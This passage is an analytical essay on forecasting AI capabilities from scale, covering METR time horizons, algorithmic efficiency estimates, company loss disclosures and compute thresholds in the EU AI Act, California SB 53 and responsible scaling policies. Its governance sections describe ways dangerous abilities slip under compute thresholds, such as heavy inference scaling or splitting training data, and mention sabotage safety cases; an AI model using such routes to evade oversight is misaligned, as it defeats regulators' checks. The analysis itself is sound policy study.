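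Some jumps may also come from comparing too few models. A developer usually releases three to five sizes, so a steep but smooth rise can fall entirely between two of them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined results from nearly 100 public models from many developers. They found that three underlying measures accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores on common benchmarks, and one general measure accounted for nearly 80 percent. Plotted against these measures, several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-curve, and results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

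Their method is limited, though, because it predicts hard abilities from easy ones. To place a new model on the curve, one needs its scores on the simpler benchmarks, or at least those of smaller models from the same family. The method doesn't predict what a developer will get for ten times the money if the way the model is trained also changes.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step, predicting task scores from loss, works. For 46 tasks from an earlier study, they tested whether the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did in 18 cases, or 39 percent. In the others, the score got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

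Small changes in the experiment could change the conclusion. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer options and differed in other ways. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could even change which of two training sets looked better.

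The 39 percent figure may understate the share of abilities that can be predicted. Lourie and colleagues counted steep S-curves as irregular, although forecasters often fit them on purpose. The models were also small, and a task that shows no trend among small models may show one among larger ones. Even so, the figure is low enough that forecasters can't assume a given task will follow the expected curve without checking.

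### Forecasts from models that fail

Abilities that none of the smaller models has are the hardest to predict. Three studies from 2026 are relevant to this problem.

Predictions from small models sometimes fail because the small models are badly set up. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to recover a scaling law for loss. They varied training settings, such as how large each adjustment to the model should be. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no usable law appeared. It became visible with 64 and accurate with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, so a forecaster who tries only a few combinations at every size may mistake poor tuning of the small models for an effect of scale. Even with good tuning, small errors compounded when the researchers extended the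 curve.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a model's scores with a small neural network instead of an S-curve. The network uses the model's scores from the first fifth of training and how well the model predicts 256,000 individual pieces of text, whereas the usual method uses only the average loss. Over 66 tasks, its mean error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for S-curves, even though the researchers gave the S-curves the true future loss. These forecasts are mostly about how a training run will continue once it has started, which is easier to predict than the abilities of a model that nobody has begun to train.

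A third approach makes the test easier until weak models can pass part of it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of a worked solution, either its beginning or a version with some words hidden. In another variant, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. The paper fitted one S-curve relating scores to both model size and hint size, then used it to predict the score of a large model with no hint.

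The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, all models below 10²² FLOP solved at most about 2 percent of the school math problems in GSM8K, while the largest solved 25.9 percent. The version of the method with a stronger model predicted this score to within 3 percentage points from models with a thousandth of the largest model's compute. The prediction from an ordinary S-curve was 13 points too low, and it hardly improved when models with up to a tenth of the largest model's compute were added.

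Across all the model families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3 points. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted a score of nearly 100 percent when the true score was 12 percent, while the forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

This is the most promising answer so far to the problem in the invented example, and the forecast was accurate on these finished models. But the largest Delphi model used only about a third of GPT-3's compute, and Delphi was the only family that its developers had built as a series for this purpose. The results were also sensitive to chance. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one training run at each level of compute instead of averaging several, the mean error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Hints also require a correct solution, so they can't be written for problems that no person or machine has solved.

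### Forecasts from the calendar

People who forecast the abilities of leading models usually don't know the models' loss or compute. They do know the release dates, so many of them extrapolate the trend in performance over time. That trend reflects both larger training runs and better methods, so a forecast based on it can be right whichever of the two caused the gains.

The relation between compute and score is more stable for some abilities than for others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of open models to estimate the highest score that a good developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this limit to the models of one period and tested it on those of the next. The limit barely changed on four of six benchmarks. It kept rising on hard mathematics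 problems, so a curve fitted to older models would have predicted scores that were too low. The test looked only a few months ahead and stayed within the range of compute already seen, so it doesn't show that the curves can be extended to larger amounts of compute.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared release date with compute as predictors of benchmark scores. Using data on 38 models, they made forecasts from several past dates, each based only on results available by then. Some forecasts predicted the benchmark score directly. Others first predicted a general measure, either a rating from users who compare chatbots' answers or a combined score on other benchmarks, and then used it to predict the benchmark score. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

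| General measure in between | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| User ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When predictions used a general measure as an intermediate step, the date predicted scores better than compute did. That makes sense if methods improve steadily, because the date reflects those improvements too. The differences are uncertain because few leading models were available to test on.

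In February 2025 the team used release dates and user ratings to forecast how agents would score on three tests in January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software fixes, they expected 54 percent with a simple setup and 87 percent with the best one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already showed a large gap, scoring about 33 percent in their own setup and 62 percent in the best public one. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, they expected 55 percent with a simple setup and 66 percent with the best one. On RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, they expected a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

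In August 2025 the forum commenter tdko put the best SWE-bench score at 75 percent, and that November Anthropic announced 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The best score therefore fell short of the forecast 87 percent on the target date, but by only about six points. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts were too conservative, because their data mostly predated reasoning models, but their forecast for the best setups was too high. Their forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench cannot be graded without January scores from comparable setups.

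### The length of tasks

The most widely cited trend over time comes from METR, which pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits an S-curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

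In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line. METR decided against fitting an S-curve to the trend because there was no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

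The doubling time has since shortened. The 2025 figures in the table come from Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the latest from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which relays a report by The Information.

| Estimate published | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, METR | 2019 to 2024 | About 7 months |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | 2024 | About 185 days |
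| August 2025, Greenblatt | 2025 up to August | About 135 days |
| January 2026, METR | Since 2023 | About 131 days |
| November 2026, METR via Faisal | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The 2025 trend would have put that length at about five and a half hours by then (50 minutes × 2^(19/7)), so the actual figure is about seven times as long. The comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

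People who knew the trend well also guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. By September the best horizon was around the top of her range. Forecasts of even faster growth have failed too. A curve from the scenario *AI 2027*, which tdko discusses, put the horizon for 80 percent success at four hours by the end of 2025. It was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, so that forecast gets the grade *not arrived*. Cotra's forecast gets the grade *held with added methods*, as does the expectation that the horizon would keep growing at least as fast as before.

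One likely reason for the faster growth is a change in training method. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, suggests that the horizon for 80 percent success stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier slope. If so, nobody could have predicted the acceleration by fitting a curve to earlier models.

The horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) had acknowledged this shortage in January, when it enlarged its collection of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a consistent error in those times,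 as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, includes longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and all the original tasks were of that kind.

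Ordinary work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons that METR's trend implies with data on how OpenAI and Google use models internally. At 80 percent success, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it warns that its tasks suit a new hire with little background better than an experienced employee. Some gap was therefore to be expected, but its size is surprising.

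The March 2025 paper forecast that within five years AI would do many software tasks that take a person a month, if the results carried over to real software work. At the latest rate, the horizon on METR's own tasks would reach four work weeks in the spring of 2027, three years early. It is too early to grade the forecast, but Naam's figures suggest that the condition about real software work is the part most likely to fail.

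## How much of the progress came from scale and how much from new methods?

A trend like METR's has two causes, larger training runs and better methods. To separate them, researchers usually measure better methods by how much compute they save. They estimate by what factor the compute needed to get the same result has fallen since last year, and that factor is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

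An early estimate comes from image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 a newer network could match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

Gains in efficiency multiply with growth in compute. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute each year, which is close to what Epoch AI estimated for leading models up to 2024, and its methods become three times as efficient. After one year, its new model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 12 times the compute. Researchers call this product effective compute. After three years it has grown by

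4³ × 3³ = 64 × 27 = 1,728

Because the gains from compute and methods multiply, each one's share of the progress is proportional to its logarithm. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, compute's share is log 4 / log 12, or 56 percent. If methods improve sixfold instead, compute's share falls to log 4 / log 24, or 44 percent. So whether scale or methods contributed more can depend on an efficiency figure that nobody knows precisely.

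### Estimates of the yearly gain

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction from 2012 to 2023. Their model allowed each parameter and token to contribute more every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. They still attributed most of the improvement, between 60 and 95 percent, to compute, because it had grown even faster.

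That estimate covers only pre-training loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. Few models have scores on the same benchmarks, so they jointly estimated each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability on a single scale. Epoch AI reports that the leading models gained about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also compared capability with training compute, and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

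The figure is higher partly because test scores also reflect post-training, including the training that produced reasoning models. But some of the difference may not be real progress. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions, and their developers are more likely to have tuned them to the tests.

Both estimates compare models that other people built for their own purposes. Patel and Han (2026) instead ran an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took publicly known recipes for building a model and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching to the newer text helped as much as using 12 times as much compute, and switching to the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times as much.

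The small models in the experiment gained from better-chosen text, which counts as a new method. They already had enough text at 20 tokens per parameter, since a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP then uses about 6 billion tokens and the 2019 collection had 9 billion. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn more of everything in the data.

The two factors multiply to 44 over six years, or a factor of about 1.9 per year. That is well below the other two estimates, perhaps because the models were so small.

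### Methods that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and Besiroglu's team had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations from the literature added less than another tenfold, so the total was under 100-fold.

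Most of the missing gain came from the transformer. The team trained transformers and LSTMs, the most common kind of recurrent network, at a range of sizes. The transformer's loss fell along a steeper curve, so its advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, the team could explain a total gain of 6,930-fold.

Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that better designs don't make the curve steeper. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer was an exception. That would also weaken Gwern's guess that recurrent networks would have worked as well with more compute, because the extra compute they needed would keep growing.

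Nobody can cleanly divide the credit between scale and new methods when a method's benefit depends on scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. In it, a mixture-of-experts design, which passes each token through only part of the network, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who goes from the old design at the small size to the new one at the large size gains a factor of 400,000 in effective compute. The design accounts for a factor of 1.1 if one counts it first, and a factor of 4 if one counts the increase in scale first.

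| Order of the changes | Credit to the design | Credit to compute |
|---|---|---|
| New design first, then more compute | 1.1× | About 364,000× |
| More compute first, then new design | 4× | 100,000× |

Both rows are correct. One can average them, but the average is a convention and doesn't measure anything in the world.

The ambiguity shrinks when the two models are closer in training compute. In another of Davidson's examples, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the gain is 3.3 times. Testing the 2026 methods with the 2025 model's compute gives a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, in which case their figures are only slightly too high. Over the 11 years that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the two ways of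 measuring gave gains of 22,000 times and less than 100 times.

Some new methods never appear in the efficiency figures. As training runs grow, they tend to become unstable, run out of memory or leave some chips idle while others finish. Patel and Han argue that much research on model design went into removing these obstacles, so it mainly made more compute usable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a similar point about engineering. If a company uses many more chips and keeps them as busy as before, an outsider sees growth in compute and no progress in methods, although the company may have needed many new techniques to do this. ViT-22B, for example, needed such a technique.

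### What the companies disclosed in late 2026

Developers know how much compute they used to train each model, so their figures should be better than outside estimates. Kaplan puts most of the 2026 Claude models at less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which supports his view that recent gains came mostly from better methods. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of those Claude models used at most about five times as much. If training compute had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, they would have used around 100 times as much.

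*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes post-training. But Vladimir Nesov replies there that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, and these include the ones that set records. A smaller model may also have been trained on a larger one's answers, as the small mathematics models were, and its own total would then leave out the compute used for the larger model.

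*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), lists many of the figures behind Kaplan's charts. The index in the table is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each company measured loss on its own data, so losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Index |
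|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The first four rows come closest to separating scale from method. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pre-training run, scored 10 points above GPT-4o. Reasoning training added 15.5 points with o1, which started from a model with almost the same loss as GPT-4o. o3 scored another 6.5 points higher, but OpenAI said it used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, so much of that gain probably came from scale. Other things also changed between these models, and Anthropic tested only the public versions of OpenAI's models.

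Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. On that evidence, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning.

The sevenfold acceleration in loss that Cotra and Denain calculated began in February 2026. For a rough idea of how much compute alone would have had to grow to explain the drop, one can apply the compute exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020. Going from a loss of about 0.90 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take

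(0.90 / 0.761)^(1/0.050) ≈ 30 times

as much compute with unchanged methods. The exponent comes from much smaller models and other text, and the formula has no floor, so the real figure would probably be higher. At fourfold growth a year, a factor of 30 is about two and a half years' worth, and OpenAI's loss fell by this much in about one.

The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. This would explain the acceleration fairly well as OpenAI catching up, with both scale and methods contributing. Anthropic's figures lend this some support because they show no sudden break. The loss of its released models fell by about 0.020 a year from March 2023 to April 2026 and by about 0.022 a year from then until November. Including Anthropic's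 best unreleased model roughly doubles the rate since April, but the fit to OpenAI's data also left out an unreleased model.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. 机器之心 says that METR found no comparable acceleration in the index of capabilities.

Two forecasts came with these disclosures. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. This forecast *cannot be graded* because OpenAI's best model is at 0.732 and he doesn't name the capabilities. Kaplan thinks that if research keeps getting more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single training run. His forecast *cannot be graded* yet either, but it is specific enough to be graded later.

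Google DeepMind gave scale more credit. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and more investment in its organization. This is consistent with Kaplan, because better methods can drive a trend while extra compute lifts one model above it. None of the three companies has published results for its old methods at the new size.

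### The compute behind new methods

Even a small training run may depend on a great deal of compute, because researchers have to try many ideas to find the few that work. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which he takes from Ryan Greenblatt:

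software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If a company quadruples its research compute and everything else stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.45, or about 1.9 times. METR had estimated that AI itself accounted for 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Once he allows for that, AI's share falls below half. The exponents are assumptions, though he says the result doesn't depend on this particular equation.

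Spending figures fit the idea that compute was used for things other than single large runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about 90 times the 2023 rate. A large part presumably went to serving customers, so the growth in research compute is uncertain.

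Some of the most valuable methods took little compute to find. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer in 2017, trained its largest model in three and a half days on eight chips. Chain-of-thought prompting required no training, but it helped only large models, so somebody had to build one before anyone could notice the effect. Compute therefore probably contributed to the discovery of new methods, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

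### Cotra's forecast of 2020

The division between scale and methods matters most for forecasts that look decades ahead. The best-known forecast based on compute is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, written in 2020 at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, mainly by comparison with the human brain and evolution. Her estimates covered many orders of magnitude. She then projected when somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much compute, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better methods. Her median date was about 2050.

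She assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years, which is slower than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown had measured for images. Ho and Besiroglu's team later found a halving time of eight months for language. The table shows how much the halving time matters by giving the number of years until a hypothetical system becomes possible. With 2020 methods, that system would need 10¹⁰ times GPT-3's compute.

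| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute grows 4× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (halving every 2.5 years) | 14 years | 34 years |
| 3× | 9 years | 15 years |
| 6× | 7 years | 10 years |

Budgets can't quadruple every year for long, so a forecast that reaches to 2050 depends heavily on the column with slower growth. In that column, raising the figure from 1.3 to 3 brings the date forward by almost two decades.

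Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that such AI would come from methods nobody had yet found, so the cost of building it with known methods was weak evidence of when it would arrive. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Alexander judged most of the report's premises sound in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), but thought it assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, which he considered the main reason its dates were too late.

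The forecast of 2050 cannot be graded until much nearer that date. The assumption about efficiency was clearly too cautious for language models, and Yudkowsky was right that it was the weakest part of the estimate. But assuming a constant sixfold gain instead could be too optimistic. If many methods help only at larger sizes, and researchers need ever more compute to find new ones, efficiency will improve more slowly once compute grows more slowly. The dates in the right-hand column would then be too early, most of all in the bottom row.

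## How much weight should safety planning give to extrapolation from scale?

Governments and AI companies rely on assumptions about compute and efficiency when they decide which models to examine, when to test them for dangerous abilities and how early to prepare. A forecast like Cotra's can do harm mainly through such decisions.

### Where laws and company plans depend on compute

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must notify the European Commission, test the models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under *Article 51* (text as of July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk, an official site), a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, and it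 must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

California's law SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A state department has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on updating these definitions.

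Companies have used growth in compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required full testing if a model's effective compute, as judged by its performance on risky subjects, was at least four times that of the last fully tested model. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered a test. Anthropic used a time limit for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. The two triggers would occur at similar intervals if effective compute grew 12-fold a year, as in the earlier example, since a fourfold increase would take just under seven months.

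Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaces the fixed multiple with a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. It still compares progress with a trend, and twice the normal rate would be one sign that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so twice the rate means 81-fold growth a year. Six months at that pace would bring a ninefold increase, more than double the increase that used to trigger a full test. With a fixed schedule, more progress would therefore happen between reports as progress sped up, which makes the extra analyses important.

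Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that the current paradigm will remain the main way to improve AI, and that abilities will not jump far ahead of inputs such as compute and research effort. They think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favor safeguards that a company can quickly add to today's training methods. To decide when to prepare safeguards against misuse, they would forecast when a model will reach a dangerous level of ability.

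Shah and colleagues' "current paradigm" includes learning, search, better algorithms and tool use as well as growth in compute and data. It covers both AlphaGo and o1, so assuming that it will continue is a much weaker claim than saying scale alone is enough, and more likely to be true. Nothing since 2025 clearly contradicts this assumption, but it *cannot be graded* yet because the main argument for it concerns progress through 2030. The assumption about jumps in capability *cannot be graded* either, because companies seldom publish the inputs. Shah and colleagues expect their plan to fail "relatively gracefully" if progress stalls, since there would be less danger to prevent. If a new paradigm took over, they would have to rethink much of the plan.

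### Abilities that arrive below the threshold

A compute threshold fails if a new method produces a dangerous ability with less compute than the threshold. This is already a practical concern. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so California's reporting duty would not cover them, although Anthropic publishes safety documents anyway. The EU's lower threshold would cover any that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

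Inference compute offers another way past a threshold. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, uses a rule of thumb in which ten times more inference compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. He imagines a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that somebody runs with 10,000 times the usual inference compute:

24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8

The model would perform like one trained with 10^26.8 (about 6 × 10²⁶) FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The studies behind his rule found exchange rates from 0.5 to 1, which give a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Even the low end reaches California's threshold, though the model would have used only a hundredth of that compute in training.

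Ord points out that many ways of using extra inference compute reach a plateau, so giving a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. The gains are also largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, though an attacker may need only a few such tasks. High running costs slow the spread of an ability. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference compute per task, its developer can run only a hundredth as many copies, which may leave some time to study it before it is widely used.

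Counting inference compute in the law would be difficult because the total depends on how people use the model. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose training lets them benefit from long reasoning. He admits this would make the rule more complicated and the cutoff less clear.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, had already called such thresholds shortsighted. She found no published justification for choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over another number, and argued that researchers can't predict abilities from compute well enough to provide one. She also noted that some small models beat much larger ones. The 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, for example, easily outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Thresholds also encourage evasion. For example, a 2023 US executive order set a lower limit for models trained mainly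 on biological data, which a developer could avoid by keeping such data below half of the total.

Aya 23 came out about two years after BLOOM. Comparisons like this show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but compute may still be informative about models from the same year. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was still a current model, argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. Kaplan's figures make this less certain, though the best models of 2026 may still have been the largest.

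The most careful defense of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), concedes much of Hooker's case. It says that compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but that none of these correlations is tight. Heim and Koessler still prefer compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training, cloud providers can check it without seeing the model, and reducing it usually makes the model worse. They argue that exceeding a threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results should then determine most of the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

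Heim and Koessler reply to Hooker that the EU and US rules already used compute mostly as a first filter, and the text of the EU law supports them. A first filter can be crude, so this answers the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk. It doesn't answer Ord, because a model below the compute threshold may never get the test that would have revealed the danger. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if somebody notices them.

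Some of Heim and Koessler's advice is also out of date. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all. Then OpenAI released o1, which had almost the same pre-training loss as GPT-4o but was far better at mathematics. Judged by pre-training compute alone, the two models would have looked nearly equal. California's broader definition is better on this point, as is the EU's, which also counts compute used to generate synthetic data.

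A fixed compute threshold can catch too many models as well as too few. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. This projection also extrapolates compute, and may prove too high if developers keep finding ways to use less of it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

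Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but evidence that many models above it are harmless is a reason to raise it. Hooker would avoid this choice by examining the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. That would keep the number of models to examine manageable, but developers could not know before training whether their models would qualify. The share of models examined would also stay the same whether few or many of them were dangerous.

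### Safety that scale was supposed to bring

If an ability arrives later than predicted, a planner has safeguards that aren't needed yet. It is a more serious error to leave out a safeguard because a larger model was expected to be safer. Models needed other training as well as scale to become truthful, and Go programs far stronger than any human still lose to attackers trained against them. Better average performance was poor evidence that these systems would be truthful or withstand attack.

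Heim and Koessler note that more capable models may fail less often and resist manipulation better, but that wider use makes their failures more serious. They say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger. Hooker adds that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorize more rare items from their training data, which may include private information. These effects appear in models far below the legal thresholds.

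Some safety arguments also depend on forecasts of ability. The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the dangerous thing. Shah and colleagues call this an inability safety case, and Anthropic expects that early arguments that AI won't commit sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Such an argument holds only until the model or its successor gains the ability, so a company that relies on it needs to know roughly how long that will take. This is hard to forecast because a new method can give a model the ability without warning.

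### A decision with invented numbers

Planners still need some expectation about the next model, and extrapolation is usually the best place to start. Forecasts of average scores have been off by about 6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in compute, while expert judgment badly underestimated progress on MATH. Assuming no change would have been worse. Shah and colleagues add that no rival to the current paradigm has a comparable record. They cite a study that found a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, technically feasible by 2030. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that tests can't cover every risk of an advanced system, which is a reason to keep a trigger that doesn't depend on tests.

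How much a forecast should count depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a developer will finish a new model in a year and worries that it will be able to break into company networks on its own. All the numbers in this example are invented. Better security and monitoring would cost $10 million. If the ability arrives and the developer hasn't prepared, the damage will be $100 million greater than it would otherwise have been. Preparing is worthwhile if

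probability × $100 million > $10 million

which means at any probability above 10 percent.

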